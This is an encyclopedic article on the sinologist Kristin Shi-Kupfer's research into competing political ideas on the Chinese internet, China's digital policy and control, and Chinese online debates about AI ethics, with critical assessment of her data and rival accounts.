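# Kristin Shi-Kupfer on China's digital policy and AI ethics debates

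## Her career and her study of competing political ideas in China

Kristin Shi-Kupfer is professor of sinology at the University of Trier in Germany and a senior associate fellow at the Mercator Institute for China Studies (MERICS), a think tank in Berlin. Most of her work concerns Chinese politics and society in the digital age. Her recurring subjects are the political ideas that compete on the Chinese internet, how the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) uses digital technology for growth and control, Chinese debates on AI ethics, and the policies that Europe and Germany should adopt in response. Because the CCP directs the Chinese government, she and many other China specialists treat the two as a single actor, the party-state.

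She studied sinology and political science from 1994 to 2001 in Trier, at Fudan University in Shanghai and at Henan University in Kaifeng, according to her University of Trier staff page, *Prof. Dr. Kristin Shi-Kupfer*. She told Désirée Meili, in *I Was in Hong Kong During the Night of the Handover* (2019), that she chose Kaifeng because she wanted to know a more traditional China as well as modern, international Shanghai. After two years in China, she thought the country was as diverse as Europe. She completed her doctorate in Bochum in 2009, on spiritual and religious groups in China after economic reforms began in 1978. From 2007 to 2011 she reported from Beijing for German-language media. She then headed a research area at MERICS from 2013 to September 2020, according to its profile *Kristin Shi-Kupfer*. During that period she worked on the study of political ideas described below and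 a 2019 report on China's digital rise. The book *Digit@l China* and a paper on AI ethics came later. She still writes with her former colleagues, and MERICS's *China Debates* page lists her as a co-author of a November 2025 report.

### MERICS and the sanctions of 2021

MERICS had more than 30 analysts in 2021, ties to two German universities and funding from a private German foundation, Times Higher Education reported in *China steps up targeting of European academics* (2021). SWP's *Statement by European Research Institute Directors*, a protest from the heads of other institutes, described MERICS as the largest European think tank devoted to China. On 22 March 2021, the Chinese foreign ministry sanctioned MERICS, ten individuals and three other institutions in response to new European Union sanctions on four Chinese officials over human rights abuses in Xinjiang. China barred the scholars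 and their families from entering the country and restricted them, and institutions associated with them, from doing business there. MERICS rejected the allegations and said it would go on publishing.

Observers disagree about how much this changed in practice. Thorsten Benner, who directs the Global Public Policy Institute (GPPi) in Berlin, told Times Higher Education that targeting a whole institute was "something entirely new", and that one European conference had already withdrawn its invitation to a sanctioned researcher. In Quartz's *Sanctions on EU academics point to worsening relations with China*, Steve Tsang of SOAS in London called the sanctions largely gesture politics, since China could always refuse a visa to anyone it disliked. Access had already been shrinking for years. Shi-Kupfer told Meili in 2019 that colleagues often did not know until the last minute whether they could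 travel, and that China's law on foreign NGOs had made cooperation riskier for Chinese partners.

How much an entry ban hinders researchers also depends on the kind of research they do. An international relations generalist, writing in GPPi's *Will I return to China* (2021), found access useful but not essential. The MERICS team, however, interviewed Chinese intellectuals in person in Beijing and Shanghai in July 2016, which an entry ban would make impossible. China decided in 2025 to lift the sanctions on members of the European Parliament, according to the Parliament's *China lifts sanctions against MEPs*, but the announcement did not cover research institutes. In June 2026 MERICS staff were still co-organising a workshop on how to study China safely, as ChinaFile reported in *Secure Research on and in China* (2026).

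### Plural opinion under censorship

Much of Shi-Kupfer's later work rests on the idea that political opinion in China stays plural even where the party-state controls what people may publish. Shi-Kupfer, Ohlberg and colleagues (2017) set out this idea at length in *Ideas and Ideologies Competing for China's Political Future*. Xi Jinping, party leader since 2012, was campaigning for a single national ideology, the "China Path", as an alternative to liberal democracy and Western economics, and they wanted to know how far Chinese internet users had accepted it.

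Censorship is part of that campaign. Authorities and platforms delete posts and close accounts, and editors are personally responsible for what they let through. Shi-Kupfer and colleagues describe how the CCP sorts disagreement into three types. The party allows open discussion of academic questions, on which it has no fixed position. Where it has a position but considers the dissenter merely mistaken, it tries to persuade. It treats views as political only if it considers them hostile and premeditated, and it suppresses them. This last category has grown under Xi. Some debate also helps the leadership learn which arguments are popular and who its opponents are.

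The first of the team's two sources of evidence was an online survey, conducted with the political scientist Daniela Stockmann in summer 2016. A Chinese polling company recruited 1,552 urban internet users from all regions except Xinjiang and Tibet. Direct questions about democracy are risky in China, so the team asked people to name the values they thought were mainstream in society, and to say how close they felt to six political labels commonly used online, such as "Mao fans" or "angry youth". The researchers then showed a draft map of opinion to 16 prominent representatives of the various camps, who proposed further labels.

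The second was a collection of social media posts from four disputes of 2015 and 2016, over foreign, economic, media and education policy. The team took 320 posts, the 20 most influential on each dispute from each of four platforms: Sina Weibo, China's main microblogging service, and the forums Tianya (general), Maoyan (liberal) and Tiexue (nationalist and military). They added relevant posts from two smaller political sites, Guanchazhe and Gongshiwang, and coded all the posts for the author's leaning and for attitudes to the CCP, to China and to the "West".

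Out of this came eleven ideological clusters, meaning groups of users who share recognisable political views without any organisation behind them.

| Cluster | What its followers want | Relation to the party line |
|---|---|---|
| Party Warriors | Defence of CCP policy on every issue | Closest of all |
| China Advocates | A distinct Chinese model, with the CCP as guarantor of stability | Close |
| Industrialists | Technological strength; results before principles | Close while policy delivers |
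| Traditionalists | Confucian hierarchy under a benevolent ruler | Useful to the party, but hostile to socialism as "foreign" |
| Flag Wavers | Retaliation against foreign critics | Unpredictable |
| Mao Lovers | A state-run economy and a strong leader | Awkward, since the party honours Mao but will not go back |
| Equality Advocates | Fair distribution and a welfare state | Supportive of social policy, critical of failures |
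| Market Lovers | Privatisation and less state | Increasingly opposed |
| Democratizers | A free press, independent courts, competitive elections | Opposed |
| Humanists | Universal values and human rights | Opposed |
| US Lovers | The same liberal values, with the United States as model | Opposed, and the most stigmatised |

Shi-Kupfer and colleagues placed the clusters on two axes, one running from universal to nationalistic values and the other from a paternalistic, repressive state to a pluralistic, laissez-faire one. The party-state's ideology lies near the middle, so critics can challenge it from several sides at once.

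### The KFC boycott

On 12 July 2016, a tribunal in The Hague rejected China's claim to historic rights in the South China Sea. Many Chinese blamed the United States. Demonstrators gathered outside branches of the American fast food chain KFC, and social media users called for a nationwide boycott. On the platforms the team examined, the boycott had broader support only on Tiexue, and most writers of widely read posts rejected it.

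Critics of the protests had very different reasons. Some nationalists argued that the protesters hurt the Chinese economy and made the country look uncivilised. One blogger who used party vocabulary about "Western enemy forces" also wanted to "boycott these idiots so the nation can rise again." Others asked why nobody demonstrated against Russia, which had actually taken Chinese territory. Liberal users criticised the police, who they believed would have stopped a liberal protest before it began. A Humanist on Maoyan wrote that dictatorships use talk of hostile foreign forces to frighten people.

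Party organizations and media were also divided. The Communist Youth League suggested on Weibo that the boycotters were really pro-American intellectuals trying to discredit patriotism. The editor of the nationalist newspaper Global Times announced that he had bought KFC that day. Finally, the news agency Xinhua and the People's Daily, the CCP's main newspaper, called for "rational patriotism". Shi-Kupfer and colleagues took the episode as evidence that users can still set the agenda, and that quarrels among nationalists can trouble the party as much as liberal criticism does.

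### What the numbers support

The authors reported that 62 percent of survey respondents wanted China to be more assertive internationally, while about 75 percent approved of the spread of Western values. They concluded that Chinese nationalism is not in itself anti-Western. Just over a third of the most influential posts came from official bodies and Party Warriors. Their share peaked at 56 percent in the dispute over media loyalty and was below 30 percent in each of the other three disputes.

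The survey figures support weaker conclusions than they seem to. None of the key questions the team published mentions assertiveness. The closest one asked whether China's national influence is too small, and "more assertive" appears to be the team's interpretation of the answers. The survey also did not define "Western values", and respondents could only call them "good" or "bad". The same people who approved of these values described US Lovers as worshippers of foreign countries, and as traitors and spies when the question used a derogatory nickname for the group. A majority said China had too little personal freedom, and a majority also put national interests above individual ones. Shi-Kupfer and colleagues acknowledged that finding out what respondents meant by "freedom" would take a new project. They also cited the Asian Barometer, a regional opinion survey, in which the share of Chinese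 respondents who always preferred democracy fell from 72 percent in 2002 to 41.5 percent in the 2014–2016 wave, though fear of answering honestly may explain part of the drop.

The survey sample reportedly mirrors China's internet users in age, gender, region and education, but it does not mirror the Chinese population as a whole and includes few rural people. Two of the survey's six labels refer to US Lovers, so it covered only five of the eleven clusters. The other six, including Democratizers and Humanists, are based on interviews and reading, as are the positions on the map. The clusters are therefore labels that Chinese users and intellectuals recognise, rather than groups derived statistically from the survey answers.

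The posts have a different weakness. The team chose disputes that were already controversial and forums with different leanings. It also took equal numbers of posts from Maoyan, with 1.1 million users, and Tianya, with 120 million. These choices made the sample bound to contain disagreement. It can show that people could make an argument in public and find readers for it, but hardly how many people agreed with it.

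Censorship also distorts the picture. For the education dispute, the team compared surviving Weibo posts with deleted ones from Weiboscope, a database of censored posts. Most of the popular deleted posts attacked the education minister and other officials who had denounced Western values, and several invoked Deng Xiaoping's policy of opening to the world against the current line. No surviving post made that argument. In the media dispute, censors removed the whole account of Ren Zhiqiang, the property tycoon whose criticism of Xi had started it. The loyal share of 56 percent therefore covers only what remained, and the true range of opinion was probably wider than the sample. This supports the claim that opinion is plural, but gives less support to the stronger claim, in the study's summary, that such plurality challenges the party, because the team found the critics too divided to combine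 and their debates too small to reach a mass audience. The results also could not easily be checked later, because the team wrote in 2017 that tighter control had already made a similar study unfeasible.

### A rival map

For *China's Ideological Spectrum* (2018), Andreas Møller Mulvad of Copenhagen Business School interviewed 28 leading Chinese intellectuals and also arrived at two axes. The first runs from socialism to capitalism, defined as public versus private ownership. The second runs from paternalism, rule by an elite that knows best, to "fraternalism", self-rule by political equals. This second axis resembles the MERICS axis between a paternalistic and a pluralistic state. Unlike MERICS, Mulvad rejects nationalism as an axis, because nearly all Chinese intellectuals, including liberals, worry about the nation. He focuses instead on the political and economic programme to which they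 attach that worry.

The MERICS data partly support his view. Only 14 percent of Humanist posts and a third of Democratizer posts took a negative view of China, so patriotism does not separate the camps well, even if belief in universal values does. His map also includes groups that are overlooked when the debate is framed as China against the West: socialists who want democracy, a legacy of the 1989 protests, and Confucians who want free markets but no popular rule. Shi-Kupfer and colleagues discuss economic disputes at length, but their map has no economic axis.

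A survey by Jennifer Pan and Yiqing Xu, summarised by Mulvad, complicates both maps. Pan and Xu, whose work was also one of the models for the MERICS map, found that political, economic and nationalist attitudes are distinct but strongly correlated. People who favour democracy also tend to favour markets and to be less nationalist. If they are right, ordinary opinion may be simpler than eleven clusters suggest, and the finer distinctions may be drawn mainly by intellectuals and committed debaters.

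### The eight indicators

Shi-Kupfer and her colleagues ended with a forecast that readers can now check. Their summary lists eight signs that would indicate a completed transition to central ideological control. They set no thresholds for words like "drastically" or "high-volume", so deciding whether the signs have appeared involves some judgement.

Three of the eight have largely come about. The party promoted a cult around its leader by writing "Xi Jinping Thought" into its constitution in October 2017, the month the study appeared, and into the state constitution in 2018. Rules that demand conformity now reach well beyond party members, notably the Patriotic Education Law, which has given duties to schools, companies and parents since January 2024. Party organs have also become much more active in private business, which the CCP leadership made an explicit aim in guidelines of September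 2020.

Four have partly come about. Gongshiwang went offline in October 2016, a year before publication, and Tianya followed in 2023, apparently for lack of money. But political debate continues elsewhere, and in 2025 MERICS published an analysis of users' comments on industrial policy on the question-and-answer site Zhihu. The state has intruded on private life, for instance by limiting minors to three hours of online gaming a week in 2021, but large numbers of Chinese still study abroad. Ideological study is compulsory for party members and pupils, but not for every citizen. Public appeals to report spies have become more common since 2023, but there have been no Maoist-style mass denunciation campaigns.

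The eighth sign, the merger of large private internet companies with state-controlled corporations, has not appeared. Instead, state investors took stakes of about one percent and a board seat in subsidiaries of firms such as ByteDance, TikTok's owner.

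## How the party-state uses digital technology for growth and control

The state holds small stakes in firms such as ByteDance as part of a wider arrangement between the CCP and China's technology companies. Shi-Kupfer and Ohlberg described this arrangement in *China's Digital Rise* (2019). They argued that Chinese digital policy serves growth, control at home and influence abroad, and that outsiders misread it if they treat it as purely economic.

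### Three aims in one policy

The CCP's legitimacy depends heavily on economic performance, so a slowdown threatens its hold on power. Its leaders hoped that digital technology would turn the "workshop of the world" into a high-tech economy. Made in China 2025, the industrial plan of May 2015, covered ten core industries, and an update in 2017 gave more weight to 5G mobile networks, AI and quantum computing. Chinese e-commerce already made up 42 percent of the world market in 2017, though the boom also brought counterfeit goods and worse labour conditions. The party is also motivated by national pride. In the official history, China led the world in science until Europe's Industrial Revolution, and the party wants to restore that position.

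Influence abroad depends partly on what the party calls "discursive power", the ability to set the concepts, norms and standards that others use. Chinese experts complained that American dominance in internet standards had held back China's industry. In 2011 China failed to win a majority in the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) for its alternative to Wi-Fi. By 2019 China ran 64 of the 249 secretariats that organise ISO's technical committees. The Digital Silk Road programme, launched in 2015, promotes Chinese cables, data centres and online trade abroad, and the standards they use.

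These aims often conflict. State-owned enterprises and the main planning agency tended to favour self-reliance, while newer industries wanted foreign capital and partners. Xi responded by concentrating decisions in small party groups at the top and upgrading the one for cyberspace to a permanent commission.

### The party-state-private nexus

Shi-Kupfer and Ohlberg use the term "party-state-private nexus" for the ties of funding, protection and control between the CCP, the state and private technology companies. The party first protected private companies by blocking foreign competitors, which left the home market to Baidu (search), Alibaba (online retail) and Tencent (messaging and games). It also let these companies raise money by listing on foreign stock exchanges.

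Governments also set up venture capital funds, eased access to bank loans, gave start-ups tax deductions and opened public contracts to favoured firms. Regulators followed an unofficial slogan, "First develop, then regulate". They delayed rules, enforced them loosely or granted exemptions so that companies could bring products to market quickly.

In return, the party set up its own committees inside the companies, brought entrepreneurs into political institutions and expected firms to promote its major projects. The state could also buy "special management shares", usually 1 to 2 percent of a listed company, which matter for the rights they can carry rather than as an investment.

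Shi-Kupfer and Ohlberg list the tools clearly but do not show how many companies each one reached or how often party committees overruled managers. Tax breaks, start-up centres and public contracts are also common in democracies, but China differs in combining them with a closed market and party organs inside firms.

The report also contains signs that the companies had become powerful in their own right. Foreign experts who helped draft China's e-commerce law, in force since January 2019, said officials were highly concerned about Alibaba's independent structures, which included separate customs arrangements and security guards. The conflict became public in November 2020, when regulators stopped the stock market listing of Alibaba's financial affiliate, Ant Group, days before trading was due to start. They fined Alibaba itself 18.2 billion yuan the following April. These actions support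 the view that the party can overrule even China's largest companies, but they also suggest that years of loose regulation had let those companies grow strong enough to worry the party.

### Law, censorship and surveillance

The Cyber Security Law of 2017 can serve both protectionism and political control. Chinese officials treat ideological and political threats, as well as technical ones, as matters of cyber security. Article 31 extends "critical information infrastructure" to industries whose failure or data leaks might seriously endanger national security, people's livelihood or the public interest, which could mean almost any industry. Companies must keep personal information and other "important data" in China and need a security assessment before sending data abroad. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, may review products used in critical infrastructure,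 including their source code.

Shi-Kupfer and Ohlberg noted that China had modelled much of its data protection on the EU's General Data Protection Regulation but had done little to limit what the government itself does with data. The Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 narrowed this gap on paper by covering state bodies too, though they need not inform people when doing so would hinder their official duties.

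Censorship meanwhile extended to private conversations. The Great Firewall, China's system for filtering internet traffic, had long blocked foreign sites. In September 2017 the CAC made the administrators of private chat groups liable for what members wrote and required providers to keep user data for six months. Vague definitions of "illegal content" encouraged users and companies to censor themselves.

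Control went furthest in Xinjiang, the northwestern region that is home to the mostly Muslim Uyghurs. The authorities built a surveillance state there in the name of fighting terrorism. Shi-Kupfer and Ohlberg called the region a testing ground for AI, because developers can improve facial recognition by training it on the huge amounts of video the authorities collect. China was also becoming an exporter of AI surveillance technology, so repression at home could help an industry grow. Weber's *Data-Centric Authoritarianism* later described a drive extending well beyond Xinjiang, in which China gathers data from public and private sources at home and abroad for social control.

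### The Social Credit System in 2019 and after

The Social Credit System, a set of databases, blacklists and local pilots that record whether people and companies obey laws and rules, became the best-known symbol of digital control in China. Shi-Kupfer and Ohlberg found that the system had separate parts with very different effects, although many foreign reports described it as a single score for every citizen.

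| Part of the system in 2019 | Run by | What it meant for individuals |
|---|---|---|
| Blacklists | Central government, nationwide | Penalties for people who defaulted on debts |
| More than 40 local pilots, besides pilots in single sectors | Mostly local governments | Ratings of behaviour in some places |
| Commercial pilots, such as Alibaba's Sesame Credit | Technology companies | Voluntary scores |
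| Central database | Central government | Pooled records, mainly from government bodies |

They warned that the system could become a powerful way to steer behaviour once the authorities linked these parts, especially if it also used data from surveillance projects like those in Xinjiang. But they thought this might not happen, because private companies had little reason to hand over their data and government departments did not like sharing theirs with each other.

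The obstacles have so far kept the warning from coming true. China still has no nationwide score for individuals, and the system remains a patchwork. Tom Abram of the Foundation for Strategic Research in Paris nevertheless called social scoring a common practice in China, in ISDP's *Why we should cooperate with China on AI regulation* (2026). That is fair for local and commercial schemes, but it can easily leave readers with the old idea that China has a national score.

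Later work at MERICS paid more attention to what people gain from digital government. In *The CCP in 2021*, Drinhausen and Lee found that the authorities kept extending their control over the internet. They also found that China had moved ahead of many Western states in digital public services and that citizens had seen tangible benefits. Commercial credit scores are also useful. Many Chinese had no bank account or paid mainly in cash, so lenders knew nothing about them, and records from payment apps gave them a way to get a loan.

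### Blockchain under central control

A blockchain is a shared record kept in identical copies on many computers, so no single participant can quietly change it. Its inventors wanted to do without a central authority, but the party-state wanted to use the technology while keeping one.

In 2017 China banned international cryptocurrencies, which it saw as a danger to financial stability. But Xi called blockchain "a breakthrough technology" in May 2018, and the eight largest Chinese blockchain centres had set aside $3.57 billion for projects since 2016. In February 2019 the CAC ordered blockchain companies to register their users and hand over personal data on request.

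The blockchain uses that survived were those that suited government administration. According to Shi-Kupfer and Ohlberg, a district of 1.3 million residents in Guangdong moved its civil administration onto a blockchain, courts accepted blockchain records as evidence, and one application tracked the movements of former prisoners. Chinese companies filed 225 of the world's 406 blockchain patents in 2017, but many held back from developing successful applications further because they could not predict the next policy. Shi-Kupfer and Ohlberg expected central control to make Chinese blockchains less robust and harder to connect with foreign ones.

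China has since gone further, banning all cryptocurrency transactions in 2021 while its central bank tested a digital currency that it issues and supervises itself. This suggests that the party can use a technology without fulfilling its political promise, but only by giving up much of what made the technology new.

### Artificial intelligence: high numbers, foreign chips

In 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go. Chinese policymakers took this as a sign of how far behind China was. In July 2017 China issued a national plan to lead the world in AI by 2030.

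By 2019 China had impressive figures for AI patents and funding, but Shi-Kupfer and Ohlberg cautioned against relying on them. China had filed 30,000 AI patents in 2018, two and a half times as many as the United States, and the city of Tianjin alone had announced €13.5 billion for AI, compared with €1.5 billion for a national fund in France. But China had about 39,000 AI researchers, less than half the American number, and it depended on foreign suppliers for chips. In 2018 a temporary American export ban had nearly bankrupted ZTE, a large maker of telecoms equipment. Some Chinese experts already feared an "AI bubble" caused by too much government money.

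They should be as cautious about some of their other figures. They put Chinese spending on quantum research at $50 billion or more, at least ten times the American level. The only programmes they give amounts for are a central government budget of €220 million and a fund of nearly $1.6 billion in Anhui province, which together come to less than $2 billion. Secret military spending may explain part of the gap, but announced plans may also exceed what was actually spent.

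The concern about chips proved justified. In October 2022 the United States began to restrict exports of advanced AI chips to China, which turned a commercial weakness into a strategic one. Chinese developers continued despite the restrictions. As of late 2026, Chinese companies make the strongest open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, though these are still some months behind the best American systems. Lin (2026) reported in *China hat keine Zeit für KI-Panik* that China's leading AI companies want to overtake their American rivals.

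China may be stronger in using AI. Genia Kostka, a specialist in Chinese digital politics, said in Freie Universität Berlin's *Inside China's digital leap* (2025) that the country leads in AI adoption, especially in healthcare, and that people accept the technology because it makes life easier. In March 2026 about 1,000 people came to Tencent's headquarters in Shenzhen to have OpenClaw, an AI agent that handles email and fills in forms, installed. Schwartz reported in *Was wirklich hinter Chinas Tech-Optimismus steckt* that the state offered companies subsidies in the millions for using it. This resembles the state support described in the 2019 report, although the money now also goes to companies that adopt a technology.

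### Does China still develop first and regulate later?

The slogan fits the early internet economy better than it fits AI. China passed laws on data security and personal information in 2021. Abram, in the ISDP interview, also lists AI rules on recommendation algorithms in 2021, deepfakes in 2022, chatbots and their training data in 2023, and labels for most AI-generated content in 2025. Companies must also register certain algorithms and models with the government. Yu (2026) notes in *China's Approach to AI* that observers often call this approach "vertical" because each rule covers one kind of technology, unlike the EU's "horizontal" AI Act, which covers many at once. China has no general AI law, although the government announced in 2023 that it would draft one.

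The rules on chatbots are the clearest exception to the slogan, because they came before the mass market. They took effect in August 2023, less than nine months after ChatGPT's release, and Baidu did not open its own chatbot to the general public until the end of that month.

AI companions, chatbots designed for emotional and sometimes intimate conversation, followed the older pattern of growth first and regulation later. The Chinese market for them was worth roughly 50 billion yuan (€6.4 billion) in 2025, according to a University of Cologne blog. Regulators did not publish draft rules to protect minors and restrict harmful content until that year.

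Political risk seems to explain much of the difference. According to Abram, Chinese regulation puts social stability and party control over information ahead of protecting citizens. A chatbot that answers freely about the party threatens stability and control immediately, whereas the harm from a companion app is slower and more private. The same was true before AI. In 2017 the CAC made chat administrators liable for political content, but no comprehensive law covered online shops full of counterfeit goods until 2019. "First develop, then regulate" therefore never fully described Chinese policy, even when Shi-Kupfer and Ohlberg quoted it.

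In 2026 the leadership also tried to set AI rules for other countries. Xi spoke at the World AI Conference in Shanghai for the first time on 17 July, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Chinas Staatschef Xi fordert Kontrolle und Offenheit bei KI* (2026). He said that AI must always stay under human control and called for laws, technical monitoring and emergency systems, according to Eschke's *Chinas Angebot an die Welt für die Ordnung der KI* (2026), written for a Chinese state website. Xi also announced a World AI Cooperation Organization based in Shanghai and 5,000 training places for developing countries. Eschke praised the organization as the first intergovernmental body to open AI governance to all interested countries, but this overlooks UNESCO, whose members adopted a recommendation on AI ethics in 2021.

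Abram thinks China wants global norms that do not threaten the party, and especially hopes to avoid restrictions based on human rights. Shi-Kupfer and Ohlberg made a similar point about discursive power seven years earlier. The party's own worries about AI are consistent with this view. When American technology leaders warned of the dangers of AI in 2026, the Chinese foreign ministry dismissed their calls for a slowdown as scaremongering. But in September the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, warned that AI could be used for "cognitive warfare" and endanger China's political and ideological security, according to Walsroder Zeitung's *China will mit KI mächtiger werden*.

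### *Digit@l China* and a less top-down account

Shi-Kupfer returned to these questions as sole author in *Digit@l China* (Shi-Kupfer 2023), a 144-page book that C.H. Beck published in February 2023. According to the publisher, the book presents China as both a surveillance dictatorship and a technological vanguard. In this account, Chinese companies first adapted foreign products and business models, then developed their own. Millions of people found new space to express themselves in forums, games and blogs, and their enthusiasm drowned out early warnings about the misuse of data. Around the time of the 2008 Beijing Olympics, the leadership began to restrict international data flows and invest systematically in Chinese technology.

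*China's Digital Rise* is mostly about ministries, plans and large companies, whereas *Digit@l China* includes software developers, civil rights activists, bloggers and hackers. Its publisher, C.H. Beck, calls it the first comprehensive study of these groups, which is a large claim for such a short book. It also raises the question of whether digital technology could still help to democratise China, a natural question given the many competing opinions Shi-Kupfer had found online.

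Daniela Stockmann, who had worked with the MERICS team on its 2016 survey, and Ting Luo of the University of Birmingham attribute more influence to ordinary users and companies. In *Governing Digital China*, Stockmann and Luo (2025) reject the "Big Brother" picture of Chinese digital rule and propose an alternative they call "popular corporatism". In Hendrix (2026), *New Book Challenges Assumptions on Digital Governance in China*, Luo compares it to a car that the government drives while companies and citizens, as passengers, also give directions.

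Companies have influence because officials need their data and skills. Local governments, for example, ask Tencent or Sina Weibo how to present the party's achievements online, and the advice shapes what those governments do. Users have some influence too, since they can leave. Stockmann and Luo found that the average Chinese internet user prefers less censorship and takes steps to protect privacy. If a platform becomes too restrictive, some people move to a less moderated one, and companies sometimes loosen their controls to keep them. Users have less influence where there are few alternatives. Almost every Chinese internet user is on WeChat, and Alibaba's Sesame Credit has only one major competitor.

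Much of this is compatible with the 2019 report, in which the state already depended on companies for social credit data. The disagreement is about emphasis, since Shi-Kupfer and Ohlberg list ways the party can steer companies, while Stockmann and Luo look at how the two sides deal with each other from day to day. The Ant Group affair suggests that this bargaining happens within limits that the party sets and can change without warning. Stockmann and Luo have better evidence on users, including a nationally representative face-to-face survey, but it only runs up to the pandemic. Stockmann told Hendrix that such political surveys are no longer possible in China, and that policy swings less between loosening and tightening under Xi than it did under his predecessor.

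Luo sees the same partnership forming around AI. A decade ago a state investment fund helped pick the winners among internet companies. Today the state has AI funds and favours companies such as Huawei. These companies depend on the state for money and data, and the state depends on them to compete with the United States.

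## Chinese debates on the ethics of AI

While the party-state and technology companies built up China's AI industry, other people in China argued about what the technology would do to them. Mao and Shi-Kupfer (2021), in *Online public discourse on artificial intelligence and ethics in China*, described these discussions as vibrant and so far unnoticed abroad. Yishu Mao works at the Max Planck Institute for the History of Science in Berlin. Shi-Kupfer and Mao's *What's hyped and what's real* (2020), a policy brief for a German expert group on innovation partnership with China, had already contrasted the state's ambitions with society's concerns.

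"Unnoticed" was a little strong, since Mao and Shi-Kupfer themselves cite an earlier study of how Chinese people write about AI. But foreign researchers had paid much more attention to China's AI strategy than to what Chinese people thought of it.

### Official principles, expert debate and public discussion

By 2021 China had official principles on AI ethics, a debate among experts and a discussion among ordinary internet users. Outsiders easily confuse them.

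*AI ethics with Chinese characteristics?* (Zhu, 2022) lists three sets of government-backed principles, from the Beijing Academy of AI, an industry alliance and the Ministry of Science and Technology. All three include values found in guidelines around the world, such as privacy, fairness and transparency. The Beijing principles also call for "symbiosis" between humans and AI, an idea from traditional Chinese thinking about harmony. Their lead author, Zeng Yi, tried to make "harmonious symbiosis" a core value of UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics. Some countries' representatives objected to the word "harmony", and the final text refers instead to "living in peaceful, just and interconnected societies". China had enough discursive power to get the idea into a global document, but only after others had reworded it.

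To study the expert debate, Zhu reviewed 262 articles from leading Chinese social science journals. The debate was very young, as 289 of the 328 articles that the initial search found for 2011 to 2020 dated from 2020. Privacy came up most often, in 99 articles, followed by equality in 95 and threats to human agency in 88. A typical complaint about inequality concerned "big data backstabbing", in which online shops use customers' data to charge them different prices for the same product.

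A more recent article on governance in the age of AI, Chen Yun's *AI 时代的数智治理* (2025), compares two schools of thought: "effective accelerationism", whose supporters want AI to advance as fast as possible, and "super-alignment", whose supporters give priority to keeping very powerful AI in line with human values. Chen argues for a humanism that avoids both utopian and doomsday thinking.

The experts often wrote the official principles themselves. Zeng Yi was also among the most prolific writers in the material that Mao and Shi-Kupfer collected. Their study adds most on the views of ordinary users, which are harder to find.

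### How Mao and Shi-Kupfer studied the debate

Mao and Shi-Kupfer compared posts on WeChat and Zhihu. WeChat is a messaging app that had over 1.2 billion monthly users in 2020 and also lets people and organisations publish articles on "public accounts". Zhihu is a question-and-answer site popular with technology workers and students. They searched both platforms for "AI ethics" and "AI morality", from the earliest posts in November 2014 to the end of 2020. After removing duplicates, advertisements for events and books, plain news reports and very short answers, they had 395 WeChat articles and 372 Zhihu answers (three for each of 124 questions).

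For each text, the researchers recorded the type of author, any foreign sources, the field where AI would be used, and whether the author saw risks, opportunities or both. They also noted up to three reasons and three recommendations. They tested the scheme together on 20 texts from each platform and then seem to have coded one platform each. They published no figure for how often they agreed, so some differences between WeChat and Zhihu may come from differences in how the two researchers coded.

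Researchers wrote 47.1 percent of the WeChat articles, media accounts 18.2 percent and the technology industry 18 percent. Tencent's research institute ran the most prolific account. On Zhihu, the general public wrote 65.3 percent of the posts.

The categories in both breakdowns overlap. Mao and Shi-Kupfer counted Zhihu users as general public if they were anonymous or gave no useful description of themselves, so this group probably includes many engineers and computer science students. On WeChat, government bodies and party-state media account for only 6.1 percent, but Mao and Shi-Kupfer counted scholars at state institutes as academics. One of the most active, Duan Weiwen, heads a department at the state-run Chinese Academy of Social Sciences. Independent organisations were almost absent. The study found one environmental NGO on WeChat and none that specialised in AI.

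### What people worried about

Only 7.1 percent of WeChat articles and 19.4 percent of Zhihu posts described AI as mainly beneficial, while 27.1 percent of the articles and 38.7 percent of the posts stressed its risks. Most of the others weighed both sides or gave no verdict.

| Concern | WeChat (%) | Zhihu (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Who is responsible when AI causes harm | 18.1 | 4.1 |
| Privacy | 16.5 | 2.9 |
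| Bias and discrimination | 16.1 | 4.7 |
| Threats to humanity or human nature | 10.3 | unclear |
| Inequality and the digital divide | 8.7 | 9.4 |
| Jobs | 8.0 | 11.7 |
| Loss of human autonomy | 7.4 | 9.4 |
| Systems nobody can understand | 5.6 | 2.3 |

Mao and Shi-Kupfer sometimes describe these figures as shares of all concerns and sometimes as shares of articles, so the ranking of concerns on each platform is more reliable than a comparison between the two platforms. They also name the future of humanity as a leading concern on Zhihu, but the percentage they give does not match their ranking.

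Even so, the two groups had different priorities. WeChat authors concentrated on problems that lawyers and regulators could work on. About two thirds of their articles cited American or European sources, and some academic articles discussed the EU's guidelines for trustworthy AI at length. Zhihu users thought more about jobs, inequality and the long-term future, and many based their idea of AI on American films such as *The Matrix*.

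Mao and Shi-Kupfer concluded that the anxiety on these platforms contradicts the common view that Chinese people are unusually positive about digital technology. Zhu's count supports them on privacy, at least among scholars. The worries have lasted. *中國人工智能立法* (2026), an article on AI legislation in a Hong Kong journal, mentions nearly the same ones as sources of a new public anxiety: discrimination by algorithms, privacy, unclear responsibility, jobs and loss of control. It argues, however, that such anxiety is a poor guide to making law.

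### An argument about jobs

In the Zhihu discussion of work, for example, one user accepted that AI would benefit humanity as a whole but not every individual. The user expected automation to concentrate wealth in fewer hands and asked whether the people who lost their jobs would really earn more. Another feared that a few powerful actors would use AI to "squeeze the interests of the majority of people".

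A third user offered a Marxist analysis. If machines replace workers, the workers can no longer afford what the machines make, so capitalists would have to hold AI back at a middling level. Without capitalists, the means of production would belong to everyone, and an elected body or AI itself could manage them. Wage labour would end, and people would work only because they wanted to. Other users expected AI to free people from tedious jobs but disagreed about how many new jobs it would create.

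This is a serious argument about who owns AI and who gains from it. It is also fairly safe to make in China, because the users blame capitalists, whom party doctrine also condemns, and do not ask what a state that controls AI might do with it.

### Remedies

Almost two thirds of the WeChat articles proposed remedies. Law and technical standards were the most common, making up 31.2 percent of recommendations, followed by sharing responsibility among scientists, companies, officials, the media and the public, at 16.4 percent. Recommendations that engineers build ethics into the design of AI systems made up 11 percent. Self-regulation by companies made up 9.9 percent, and most of the people who recommended it worked for technology companies.

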